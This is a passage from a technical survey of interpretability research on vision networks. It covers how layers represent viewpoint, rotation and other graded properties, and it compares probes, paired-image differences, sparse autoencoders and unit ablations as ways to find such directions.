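Many of the networks in which invariance to pose fell had learned from class labels or without any text, which is not what one would expect from the training goal alone. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) makes the usual argument that a network trained only on class labels should learn features that stay stable when the viewpoint changes, since the viewpoint doesn't affect the label. A network trained on captions has more reason to keep orientation, because captions may mention it.

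The fall in invariance may be partly due to how invariance is defined. It depends on a property's share of the total variance, so if lighting and background account for a smaller share, pose and viewpoint account for a larger one, even if the responses to them haven't grown. The fall therefore doesn't show that training made networks more sensitive to pose in absolute terms.

The names of the properties are also broader than the image changes they describe. "Lighting" meant random changes to the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the whole image, so the direction of the light and the shadows stayed the same. "Camera viewpoint" meant cropping the image. Some of the networks had been trained to treat versions of an image altered in these ways alike, so their invariance to "lighting" may come directly from that training.

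Hill and colleagues varied the actual illumination of rendered heads, lighting each one either evenly or with a spotlight. As Parde and colleagues describe the result, images in the top layer of the face network grouped by person, then by lighting within each person, and then by viewpoint within each lighting condition. The layer still carried enough information to tell the two kinds of lighting apart, so the network evidently did not have to discard lighting information to recognize people under changing light.

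Expression behaves similarly. In *Challenging the Classical View*, Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023) trained one small network to recognize people and another to recognize expressions. They tested both on photographs of 70 people, each showing seven expressions from several viewpoints, which is close to ideal for separating identity from expression. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier on two viewpoints and tested it on a third. Expression could be decoded more accurately from later layers of the identity network, and identity from later layers of the expression network, although neither network was trained on the other's task. The features that distinguished people also became closer to orthogonal to those that distinguished expressions from layer to layer.

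The identity network was weak, with 26.5% accuracy on new photographs, though chance was only 0.06%. A stronger network might separate the two properties more completely or discard more information. Even so, the results fit the rise in factorization from V4 to IT better than the older idea that each stage of vision discards information its task doesn't need.

When a network does discard a property, a labeller can't see the loss directly, because the property leaves no trace in the activations. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) makes the loss visible by using a second network to generate many realistic images that should produce the same activations as a given image. The layer has kept the information that stays the same across these images and lost the information that varies. If the lighting changed from picture to picture and the face didn't, the layer would be invariant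 to lighting for that face. These variations show the null space of the whole layer, which is much smaller than that of one unit. The second network can generate only what it has learned to draw, so the method could miss a kind of change that was absent from the training data.

### Curve detectors

Researchers have studied mostly the top layers of face networks, but lower layers may represent a transformation quite differently. In the early layers of InceptionV1, rotating the image shifts the response from one unit to the next rather than steadily increasing one unit's response.

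Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten units in one early layer, focusing on unit 379. Many of the photographs that excite it most contain clocks, so a label based on top-activating images might well be "clocks". To test what activates the unit, they drew curves and varied the orientation and radius separately. Some plain drawings raised its response to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The response depended mainly on orientation, with a bell-shaped peak, and changed little with colour, brightness or whether the shape was filled in.

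They also drew a series of shapes that changed gradually from two straight lines meeting at an angle to a smooth arc. The unit responded somewhat when one of the lines had the right slope, and its strongest response rose as the shape became rounder. These results show that "curve" is a better label than "anything with this orientation", and that the unit has no sharp boundary between curves and other shapes. The cat-and-car unit has not yet been tested with a graded series like this.

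The results for photographs were less clear. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the unit's responses. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation, after accounting for how often each level of response occurs. The rest came from photographs in which Cammarata had seen no curve, although further analysis found faint curves in many of them. Tiny changes to the drawn curves could also shift the response by several standard deviations, so the unit's tuning is less smooth than the bell shape suggests.

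Even so, this is probably the best case for labelling single units in a vision network. The label names the property, holds across changes of colour and brightness, and is precise enough to support a reconstruction. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers set the weights of artificial curve units by hand, and these responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did. However, the ten units cover some orientations poorly. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes further curve detectors for those orientations, but they are combinations of units, so labelling every unit correctly would still miss them.

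### Rotations that return to their start

A complete turn restores the original image and therefore the original activations, so a straight transformation axis can't cover the whole turn. Let **a**(θ) be the activations after the image has turned by θ degrees. For any direction **u**, the reading **u**·**a**(θ) is the same at 0 and 360 degrees, so it can't increase steadily with the angle.

The layer instead works like four simplified curve detectors with preferred orientations θᵢ of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each responds as max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ)). Subtracting the third response from the first gives x, and subtracting the fourth from the second gives y.

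| Angle | Responses of the four units | (x, y) | Direction of movement as the turn continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 45° | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| 360° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The point (x, y) travels round a circle, and it takes both directions to give the angle exactly. The last column shows that at 180 degrees the activations move in exactly the opposite direction from at the start, so it makes no sense to ask for a single transformation axis. The movement averages to zero over the whole turn, so a researcher who averaged over images at every angle would conclude that the layer doesn't respond to rotation.

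The circle also makes ramps harder to distinguish from bumps. A unit with the response max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ) − 0.7) is silent more than about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, much like a real curve detector, so its response forms a bump when plotted against the angle. But cos(θ − θᵢ) is a weighted sum of x and y, so in the plane of the circle the response is a ramp with a threshold. It looks like a bump only because the images lie on a circle and just one arc of that circle is above the threshold. Whether the unit has an axis code therefore depends on whether one measures orientation in degrees or by its sine and cosine.

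A full rotation of the head, including the back, must trace a closed path, but a straight axis can still represent part of a turn. The path from frontal to profile is open, which is why Parde and colleagues could read the head's angle with a linear method.

Loops are also a problem when a network has to handle different shapes. Facebook AI's *Building AI that can understand variation in the world around us* (2021), by Mark Ibrahim and Diane Bouchacourt, explains this with an equilateral triangle. The triangle looks the same after a 120-degree turn, so a part of the network reserved for orientation must give the same output for both positions. If one corner has a tiny dot, the two positions differ and their outputs should be well apart, even though each picture is almost identical to the plain triangle. The output would have to jump when the dot is added, which isn't possible because networks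 compute continuous functions.

A network can avoid the jump if the loop shrinks as the dot fades, so that turning the triangle moves the activations less and less, and finally not at all. But the size of the movement then depends on the shape, so the layer no longer keeps orientation separate from shape. Facebook AI reports that the standard approach, which gives each property its own part of the representation, worked for a single digit or one class of object but failed with several classes of shape.

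Ibrahim and Bouchacourt propose to let a transformation change the whole representation. For the circle, turning the image by α replaces (x, y) with

(x cos α − y sin α, x sin α + y cos α)

This is multiplication by a matrix, whereas movement along a straight axis adds the same vector **t** to every image. These matrices combine as real turns do, so 90 degrees followed by 30 gives 120. A network trained with such matrices learned transformations for several classes at once. Ibrahim and Bouchacourt describe the work as largely theoretical, and they had to specify the transformations in advance. In a photograph, turning an object also uncovers parts of the background, so the image doesn't follow the mathematics exactly. The triangle argument rules out one simple arrangement, but finding out which arrangement an ordinary network has learned requires measurement.

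### Rotation in vision transformers

Recent measurements mostly concern vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and process the patches as a list of vectors. Many use DINOv2, a model trained without labels. The shape of the test image matters, as the triangle suggests. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) rotated a handwritten Japanese character to 360 different angles and passed the images through DINOv2 and two convolutional networks. It used this character because it has little symmetry of its own. A zero looks nearly the same after half a turn, and that symmetry would have been mixed up with the one being studied.

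The simplest measurement compares the activations for an image with those for a rotated copy. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between the two fell as the angle grew in every model tested, so none of them is invariant to rotation. Similarity fell fastest in DINOv2 and more slowly in SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, and in the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL. But similarity measures only how much the activations change, and the same drop could come from a factorized layer, where the change is harmless, or from an entangled one.

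*What DINO saw* (2026) comes closer to telling these apart. The researchers trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's activations to name the object at each position in upright photographs. They then rotated the photographs by 90 degrees, computed the activations, and rotated the resulting map back to realign the positions. The overlap between the predicted and true objects fell from 0.762 to 0.456, where 1 is perfect. Turning the photographs upside down reduced the overlap by a similar amount, but shifting them sideways, with the part that left one edge returning at the other, barely changed it. Rotation must therefore have moved the activations along the directions that the classifier used to name objects.

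A version of the transformer without position codes, which mark where each patch lies, did no better, at 0.436, so rotation must also change the patches' contents. The classifier had seen only upright pictures, and one trained on all orientations might find directions that rotation disturbs less. The result applies to directions found from ordinary photographs, which are also the source of most labels.

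If rotation doesn't add a fixed vector to the activations, it may multiply them by a matrix. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) tests this in DINOv2 by fitting one linear map for all images, from each image's activations to those of its transformed version. A stricter fit allows only maps that preserve lengths and angles, like the rotation of the circle. The table gives the share of variance each map explained, and a negative number means the map did worse than always predicting the average.

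| Change to the image | Any linear map | Length-preserving map |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 10 to 50 pixels | 0.71 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.51 |
| Turn within the picture, 30° to 90° | 0.43 to 0.45 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Turn in depth, 30° to 90° | 0.27 to 0.36 | −0.25 to 0.02 |

A single map describes shifts fairly well, rotations in the image plane only partly, and rotations in depth poorly. The paper links the poor fit for rotations in depth to the fact that the order of rotations about different axes changes the result. That can't be the whole reason, because each of these tests used rotations about a single axis, for which order doesn't matter.

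A simpler reason is that a turn in depth brings new surfaces into view. The front of a mug doesn't show whether there is a handle behind it, so no map, linear or otherwise, could predict the activations for the back from those for the front. Faces are easier because one side largely predicts the other and all faces have the same layout. So a viewpoint axis that works well for heads may be little evidence that one would work for mugs.

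## Searches for directions in trained networks

A viewpoint axis that works for heads may not work for mugs, so an axis found with one set of images has to be tested on another. Labels, or pairs of images that differ in only one respect, make the axis easier to find. Some methods need neither and look for structure in the activations.

### Probes, regression and concept vectors

When the property is a number, such as the angle of a head, ordinary regression will do. The researcher records a layer's activations **a** for many images, along with the property y, and finds the weights **w** and constant b that minimize

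Σ(y − **w**·**a** − b)² + λ|**w**|²

The last term discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The direction **w** then predicts y for new images.

For a yes-or-no property, the equivalent is a linear probe, a classifier that draws a flat boundary through activation space. Been Kim and colleagues based an explanation method on such classifiers in 2018. O'Mahony and colleagues describe the method as collecting examples of a concept and random counterexamples, then training a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A version that needs less computation, the difference in means, subtracts the average activations of the counterexamples from those of the examples.

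Regression suits a graded property such as age better than classification does. A classifier trained on "old" and "young" faces finds a direction that separates the two groups, whether a face's position along it rises evenly with age or jumps at 50. Plotting position against age for new faces would distinguish the two cases.

A probe must be tested on new images because it has one weight for each unit. In a layer of 768 units, it can nearly always separate 769 training images perfectly, even with random labels. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) compares how brains and networks represent the difference between two images. If a linear readout of an axis explains none of the variance in held-out data, the study sensibly marks that axis as inadequate for that model and does not look for a nonlinear substitute.

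Testing on new images doesn't help separate correlated properties, since the new images usually have the same correlations. Suppose a layer has one unit for age and one for grey hair, and the two properties have a correlation of 0.5. The average activations move along (0.5, 1) as hair gets greyer, because people with greyer hair tend to be older, and along (1, 0.5) as faces get older. These directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, even though the layer keeps the properties in separate units.

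Regression from the units to greyness avoids this mistake if the units are free of noise, because it puts all its weight on the hair unit. But if the hair unit has noise as large as the signal, the best weights are 0.29 on age and 0.43 on hair, because age then helps to predict greyness.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a case from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The concept vectors for "beard" and "necktie" point in nearly the same direction. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) finds such cases by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of concept vectors. A high value is a warning, but it doesn't show whether the overlap comes from the network or the photographs. Forcing the vectors to be perpendicular removes the overlap in either case, which is wrong if the network's own directions overlap.

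### Reading a concept and writing it

A probe's weights say how to read a concept, which may differ from how the activations move when the concept becomes stronger. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, look for both directions together. In the simplest version of their model, the activations for one patch of an image are

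**a** = α**s** + β**q**

where α is the strength of the concept, **s** is its encoding direction, and β**q** is unrelated variation. A decoding direction **w** recovers α exactly if **w**·**s** = 1 and **w**·**q** = 0.

For example, suppose the concept moves the activations along **s** = (1, 0), while lighting moves them along **q** = (0.6, 0.8). The only **w** that meets both conditions is (1, −0.75). Unit 2 carries no information about the concept, and the probe uses it only to cancel the lighting, so its negative weight doesn't mean that it signals the concept's absence. A large weight in a probe is therefore a poor reason to label a unit.

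With the readings z = **w**·**a**, one can estimate the encoding direction as

**s** = cov(**a**, z) / var(z)

This works if the concept's strength is independent of everything else in the patch. Often it isn't, because a patch that shows a car seldom shows a tree. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore use only patches that contain the concept. In a synthetic test with three mutually exclusive concepts, the estimates matched the true directions with this restriction and were less reliable without it.

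They also checked the pairs in real networks. Starting from an image containing the concept, they adjusted the pixels to raise the reading along **w** and recorded how the activations changed. In two networks, about 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this change.

### Subtracting pairs of images

Paired images give the encoding direction without a probe, and they avoid the beard-and-necktie problem if only one property changes. The procedure has four steps:

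1. Take two images of each of n objects, identical except for the change of interest, and subtract the activations: **d**ᵢ = **a**ᵢ(after) − **a**ᵢ(before).
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the differences for every two objects. If the change has an axis, the average should be well above zero.
3. Average the differences to get **t** = (**d**₁ + … + **d**ₙ)/n, and divide by its length to get the direction **u**.
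4. For objects left out of the average, compute **u**·**d**. If the axis holds for them, the results will be positive and of similar size.

The next table gives invented activations for a two-unit layer when each object turns 30 degrees to the right. The average direction, **u** = (0.79, −0.62), is calculated from the first three heads.

| Object | Before | After | Difference | Movement along **u** |
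|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.8, 1.4) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 |
| Head 2 | (3.0, 0.5) | (3.9, 0.1) | (0.9, −0.4) | 0.96 |
| Head 3 | (0.5, 1.5) | (1.1, 0.7) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.97 |
| Head 4 (held out) | (2.0, 1.0) | (2.7, 0.3) | (0.7, −0.7) | 0.98 |
| Mug (held out) | (2.0, 3.0) | (1.9, 3.5) | (−0.1, 0.5) | −0.39 |

The three differences have an average cosine similarity of 0.94, and the direction also applies to a fourth head but not to the mug. Even for heads, it doesn't give the viewpoint from a single image. Head 2 has a value of about 2.1 along **u** when it faces forward, while head 1 has a value of about 0.6 after turning, because the heads have different starting values. Determining the viewpoint of an unfamiliar head requires a direction along which heads differ little.

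If each difference in a real layer is a shared movement plus an unrelated remainder, the average cosine similarity between differences is roughly the shared fraction of the squared movement. Two random directions among 768 units have a cosine similarity of about 0, give or take 0.04. An average of 0.2 is therefore far above chance, yet four-fifths of the squared movement is specific to each object. With 100 pairs, one could still find the shared direction to within about 11 degrees.

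The pairs must not share images. If **a**, **b** and **c** are unrelated images, the differences **b** − **a** and **c** − **a** have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 just because both contain **a**.

*DiRGeo* (2026) tests many kinds of change on source images held out of training, using three networks: DINOv2, CLIP (trained on images and text), and a transformer trained to classify. The method distinguished the true direction of change from reversed or shuffled versions better than chance in all 170 combinations of change and layer. But it learns a field, in which the direction can depend on the starting point, so the result doesn't require one straight axis for all images.

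Differences between representations can also reflect something other than the intended change. *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (2026) applies subtraction to ARC, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. It uses the difference for a single pair of grids to identify which of hundreds of rules produced the pair, a task on which chance accuracy is 0.13%. Many rules involve particular colours, so the study randomly recoloured the test pair, and accuracy for pretrained networks fell to about 59%. Accuracy rose to between 75.5% and 77.5% when the study also recoloured every reference pair, so that colour no longer helped to identify the rule. Raw pixels reached 43.9% with their original colours, so the networks' differences contain information about the rules beyond colour.

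The hardest test of a concept's direction is whether it stays the same across different kinds of image. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) test, for example, whether the step from two to three has the same direction for handwritten digits as for hand gestures, and whether "clean to dirty" has the same direction for a kitchen as for a carpet. They studied 46 networks and 10 families of concepts, including number, age and object identity. Within one kind of image, nearly all the networks had statistically significant directions. Across kinds, several networks had different directions for the same change. Networks with more consistent directions within each kind also tended to have more consistent directions across kinds.

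A test on held-out objects would have missed this split. Suppose the "clean to dirty" directions for kitchens and carpets are perpendicular and equal in length. Their average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so it would work on new kitchens and new carpets. But a direction found from kitchens alone would not separate clean carpets from dirty ones. A test for a general axis therefore has to hold out a whole kind of image, such as all carpets.

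### Principal components and non-negative parts

Without labels, a researcher must assume what a meaningful direction looks like. Researchers who use principal component analysis assume that it has high variance and is perpendicular to the others. The method suits axes in that an image can have a positive or negative position along each component. But variance alone may not single out any direction. The two mixed units from the theory section, 0.8v + 0.6a and −0.6v + 0.8a, have equal variances and no correlation if viewpoint and age are independent and equally variable. Every pair of perpendicular directions then describes the layer equally well, so the analysis cannot distinguish viewpoint and age from any other pair.

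Non-negative matrix factorization instead approximates the activations as **A** ≈ **ZD**, where each row of **D** is a direction, **Z** gives the amount of each direction in each image, and neither matrix has negative entries. Images then become sums of parts that people often find easy to name. The method can't handle layers with negative activations. It also can't represent a direction that raises some units and lowers others, as the viewpoint direction in the paired example does. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that it returns the units themselves when there are as many parts as units.

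### Sparse autoencoders and the split axis

A sparse autoencoder allows many more directions than units but tries to use only a few for each image. In a common form, it computes

**z** = max(0, **Wa** + **b**)

**â** = **Dz** + **c**

and learns weights that minimize |**a** − **â**|² + λΣzᵢ. Each column of **D** is a learned direction, or feature, and zᵢ is the amount of it. The last term favours small, sparse values of **z**. Some versions drop that term and keep only the k largest values.

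This method produced the extra curve detectors in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, along with features that closely match the known curve units.

The restriction to positive amounts causes trouble for an axis with two ends. Let s run from −1 for the youngest faces to 1 for the oldest, and let age move the activations by s**u**. A signed coefficient could describe this with one feature. A positive-only autoencoder normally needs two:

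s**u** = max(0, s)**u** + max(0, −s)(−**u**)

The first feature, "old", and the second, "young", have exactly opposite directions. Setting the constant **c** to −**u**, the young end of the axis, and using a single feature of size s + 1 would avoid this split, although *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) treats it as unavoidable. But that single feature is active in nearly every image, with an average size of 1 if ages are evenly spread. The two opposed features have a combined average size of 0.5, so the penalty on **z** is smaller with the split. With many axes, the single-feature solution would also keep a feature active for every axis, which a strict limit on active features rules out.

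Four checks help to find a split axis:

1. Subtract the average activations from the learned directions if they include that average. Two directions **m** + **u** and **m** − **u** have a cosine similarity of 0 when **m** and **u** are perpendicular and equally long, which hides the opposition.
2. Look for pairs with a cosine similarity near −1.
3. Check that the two features are seldom active in the same image or patch.
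4. Vary the property in small steps, and see whether the first feature minus the second rises steadily through zero.

In non-negative factorization, the second check is useless, because two directions without negative entries can't have a negative cosine similarity.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a positive-only autoencoder on 1.4 million photographs to describe each patch's 768 DINOv2 activations with at most about eight of 32,000 features. It explained over 88% of the variance. A small number of feature pairs were nearly exact opposites, including left and right, white and black shirts, and vertical and horizontal lines. Chance can't explain these pairs, because the most opposed pair among 32,000 random directions in this space would have a cosine similarity of only about −0.2.

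Three other features were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch lay on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture. These look like a horizontal axis split into two features and a vertical axis with only one end named. Fel and colleagues also trained linear decoders to read a patch's position at each layer. Position took up many dimensions in early layers but had shrunk to a plane by the last layers, with horizontal and vertical position as graded coordinates. They compare this to a change from cells that each prefer one place to an axis code like that of Chang and Tsao. Someone labelling only the sparse features might not notice this axis code.

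An obvious remedy is to allow negative coefficients. Zhu and colleagues keep the k coefficients with the largest absolute values. In a language model, one of their features was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. But a signed feature can also store two unrelated things at its two ends. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) built another signed autoencoder for language models and had its features judged blind. Opposites that a person could name were rare in this and every other autoencoder they tested. Between 4% and 77% of features had enough activity on both sides to measure, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. Nobody has reported a similar audit for vision networks, so an opposed pair in DINOv2 is only a candidate for an axis until someone tests it with images that vary gradually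 between the two ends.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn substantially different features. Some of this variation is inevitable because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together. For example, if grey hair and wrinkles always appeared together, one feature for both would reconstruct the activations as well as two.

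Fel and colleagues make the learned directions more repeatable by requiring each one to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that add up to 1. A repeatable direction may still combine two properties that always occur together in the photographs.

One can measure stability by training two autoencoders, matching their directions one-to-one and reporting the cosine similarities. These need to be compared with a chance level, because even a random direction in a space of 768 units has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the closest of 32,000 random features. The features in real dictionaries lie mostly in fewer dimensions, which raises that figure. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations are therefore a fairer baseline than completely random ones.

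### The margin over single units

O'Mahony and colleagues report that images project much more strongly onto their concept vectors than onto the starting unit. This is bound to happen for the images used to make each vector, because the vector is their average activation scaled to length 1, and no other direction of length 1 gives them a higher average projection. A random group of photographs would show the same advantage over any unit. A useful comparison would average random groups drawn from the same top-activating images and test both kinds of vector on new images.

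Doumanoglou and colleagues provide a better comparison. In the last convolutional layer of five networks, they learned as many directions as there were units, without using labels, and then labelled both the directions and the units with Network Dissection. Precision is the share of the patches a direction picks out that show its concept, and recall is the share of the concept's patches that the direction finds. The figures are averages over each set, for the version of the method with the best precision in most of the networks.

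| Network | Number of units | Precision, units | Precision, learned directions | Recall, units | Recall, learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| EfficientNet | 1,280 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| VGG16 | 512 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The learned directions produce fewer false positives than single units, by a wide margin in every network except VGG16, but they still miss most of the patches that show their concept. The size of their advantage also depends on the measure. In ResNet18, 407 of the 512 learned directions passed Network Dissection's threshold for an interpretable detector, compared with 414 of the units, but the directions matched 264 distinct labels and the units only 204. In four of the five networks, moving the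 activations along the learned directions affected the outputs no more than moving single units did.

These margins mostly concern categories. Network Dissection's labels include no head angles or ages, and the training favors directions that classify each patch as clearly in or clearly out. A direction along which a property changes gradually would match the labels poorly and score poorly in training. The study is good evidence that units are not the best detectors of nameable categories in these layers, but it does not show how much better directions are for graded properties.

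### What 162 networks have in common

If a direction reflects the visual world rather than one network's training, other networks should have something like it. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for such dimensions in 162 networks. Activation spaces differ in size from one network to the next, so they compared how each network arranged the same 22,248 photographs of objects. For images i and j, they computed the similarity

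Sᵢⱼ = exp(−|**a**ᵢ − **a**ⱼ|² / 2σ²)

and approximated the full table of similarities as **S** ≈ **WW**ᵀ, with no negative entries in **W**. Each of the 50 columns of **W** is a dimension, which gives every photograph a weight. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine similarity with its matched dimension in each other network, corrected for the match expected after shuffling the images.

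The 8,100 dimensions scored from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same network typically reached only 0.84, so the best dimensions were about two-thirds as consistent as the method allows. Pixels, random noise and untrained networks scored near zero. Neither a network's size nor its accuracy predicted its score.

People looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no interpretable theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mainly separated categories of object, with about 78% of their variance between categories. In the least universal dimensions, about 71% of the variance was within categories, where differences in viewpoint, texture and colour would appear. The least universal dimensions mattered just as much as the most universal ones to how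 each network arranged the images.

So the networks are most similar in how they represent what an object is, and less similar in how they represent changes that leave it the same object. The method may contribute to this. Two images at opposite ends of an axis have little similarity, and a non-negative dimension can't give one of them a negative weight, so an axis for viewpoint would probably be split into two dimensions, "facing left" and "facing right". The raters also saw only the images with the highest weights on each dimension. Mahner and colleagues did not score single units, and they acknowledge that their decomposition can't recover features stored in superposition.

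### Autoencoders for rotated images

A standard autoencoder trained on rotated images may need a separate feature for the same object in every orientation. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) introduces a method that instead learns features that each include a direction for every rotation of the image. In one layer of InceptionV1, the directions in its curve features repeated after 360 degrees of rotation and those in a line feature after 180, as the shapes do.

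Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the object from its orientation. They train an autoencoder to give the same features for an image and its rotated copies, and separately fit a matrix **M** that predicts what a quarter turn does to the activations:

**a**(image after p quarter turns) ≈ **M**ᵖ**a**(image)

They report that **M** explains at least 88% of the variance in every network they tested. But some networks hardly respond to rotation, so predicting no change can also score well. The last column below shows how much of the remaining error **M** removes.

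| Network and images | Variance explained, no change | Variance explained, **M** | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, simple shapes | 0.18 | 0.99 | 99% |
| Fully connected autoencoder, simple shapes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 0.95 | 0.98 | 62% |
| Galaxy classifier, galaxies | 0.91 | 0.94 | 37% |
| DinoBloom, blood cells | 0.78 | 0.88 | 48% |

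One matrix describes rotation almost perfectly in the two small networks trained on the shapes, but only partly in the larger networks with photographs.

Probes that used the new autoencoder's features or reconstructions identified shapes, galaxies and blood cells more accurately than probes on standard autoencoders, including some with four times as many features. The new autoencoder was usually worse at reconstructing the activations for galaxies and blood cells, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found useful directions. Probes on the original activations were often even more accurate, so the benefit of the new autoencoder is that it provides a short list of features to examine.

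### Regions instead of directions

Some concepts may not be directions. Fel and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 represents each image patch as a sum of several mixtures. Each mixture is a weighted average of a few points called archetypes, with positive weights that add up to 1. For example, one mixture might place a patch among the animals, close to "rabbit", another among the colours, close to "brown", and a third among textures. The possible mixtures of one set of archetypes fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

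With two landmarks **p** and **q**, a mixture is

(1 − m)**p** + m**q** = **p** + m(**q** − **p**)

where m runs from 0 to 1. This is an ordinary axis with two ends. With three landmarks, the region is a triangle, which takes two axes to describe, and no single direction ranks all three kinds of mixture. The proposal therefore allows graded coding but puts limits on it. Moving past **q** leads to activations that no image produces.

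Part of the argument comes from how attention works in transformers. An attention head, the component that passes information between patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. The layer adds the outputs of its heads together, so the result lies in a sum of convex regions. The proof does not extend to the nonlinear steps between attention layers.

The evidence from activations is suggestive. Straight lines between two patches soon leave the region that real patches occupy, while paths through neighbouring patches stay close to it. Ten archetypes per image also reconstructed patches better than the autoencoder did, but the archetypes are fitted to each image, whereas the autoencoder must use the same dictionary for all images. Mixtures of ten points also span at most nine dimensions, and nine principal components fitted to the same image would do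 at least as well. The result mainly shows that the patches of one image vary along few dimensions. Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say that other geometries could produce it.

They also prove that the activations of one layer don't generally determine which regions were added together. For example, adding every point of an equilateral triangle to every point of the same triangle turned upside down gives a regular hexagon, but so can adding three line segments. A layer whose activations filled that hexagon might therefore combine two choices, each among three landmarks, or three graded properties. The possible activations would be the same in both cases, although their frequencies might differ. Images that change one property in small steps could distinguish the two cases, since a graded property should move the activations along a single straight segment whatever the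 other properties are.

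## Interventions: switching off units and moving along axes

A direction can follow viewpoint closely in new images and still have no effect on what the network does. Suppose y is one of the network's outputs, such as its score for "ski resort". A small change **d** in a layer's activations changes y by about

**g**·**d** = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

where gᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to unit i. A unit's top-activating images reveal nothing about its slope. If the slope is zero, the unit has no effect on the output, however well its label fits. Nor does any direction at right angles to **g**.

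Robot-control models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that linear probes easily decode the instruction from the models' activations, even on tasks where the instruction has little effect on the robot's behaviour because the scene already makes the task clear.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared units' activations with their effects on the output in ResNet-50. In its simplest form, a unit's contribution to an output is its activation times the output's slope with respect to that activation, aᵢgᵢ. Rectified units never have negative activations, but their contributions can be negative, so a unit may respond strongly to an image and still count against the network's answer. In every layer they examined, a few channels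 accounted for a larger share of the total contribution than of the total activation.

A slope describes only small changes. To test larger ones, researchers intervene by setting some activations to new values and running the rest of the network. Removing a unit shows whether the network depends on it. Moving the activations along a direction shows whether the output changes gradually, as an axis code requires.

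### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units from three image classifiers, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They first measured how selective each unit was:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average response to the class it responds to most strongly, and μ_rest is its average response to all the others. The index is 1 if the unit responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all. Selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing a unit would do. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where early layers produced most of the negative relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded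 that methods based on highly selective units might be misleading.

They also warned that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for features. A unit that tracks viewpoint perfectly scores close to 0 on this index if objects of every class appear from every angle. It would therefore count as unselective, but the finding that unselective units matter gives no reason to doubt that this unit represents viewpoint.

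Setting a unit to zero is also an awkward test for a ramp. In the earlier eye-height example, r = 10 + 0.2h, a response of zero corresponds to eyes 50 pixels from their average height, so later layers would receive the value for an extreme face on every image. Fixing the response at its average of 10 would be fairer. In CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. I would expect this for units that don't respond to most images, because their usual value is zero.

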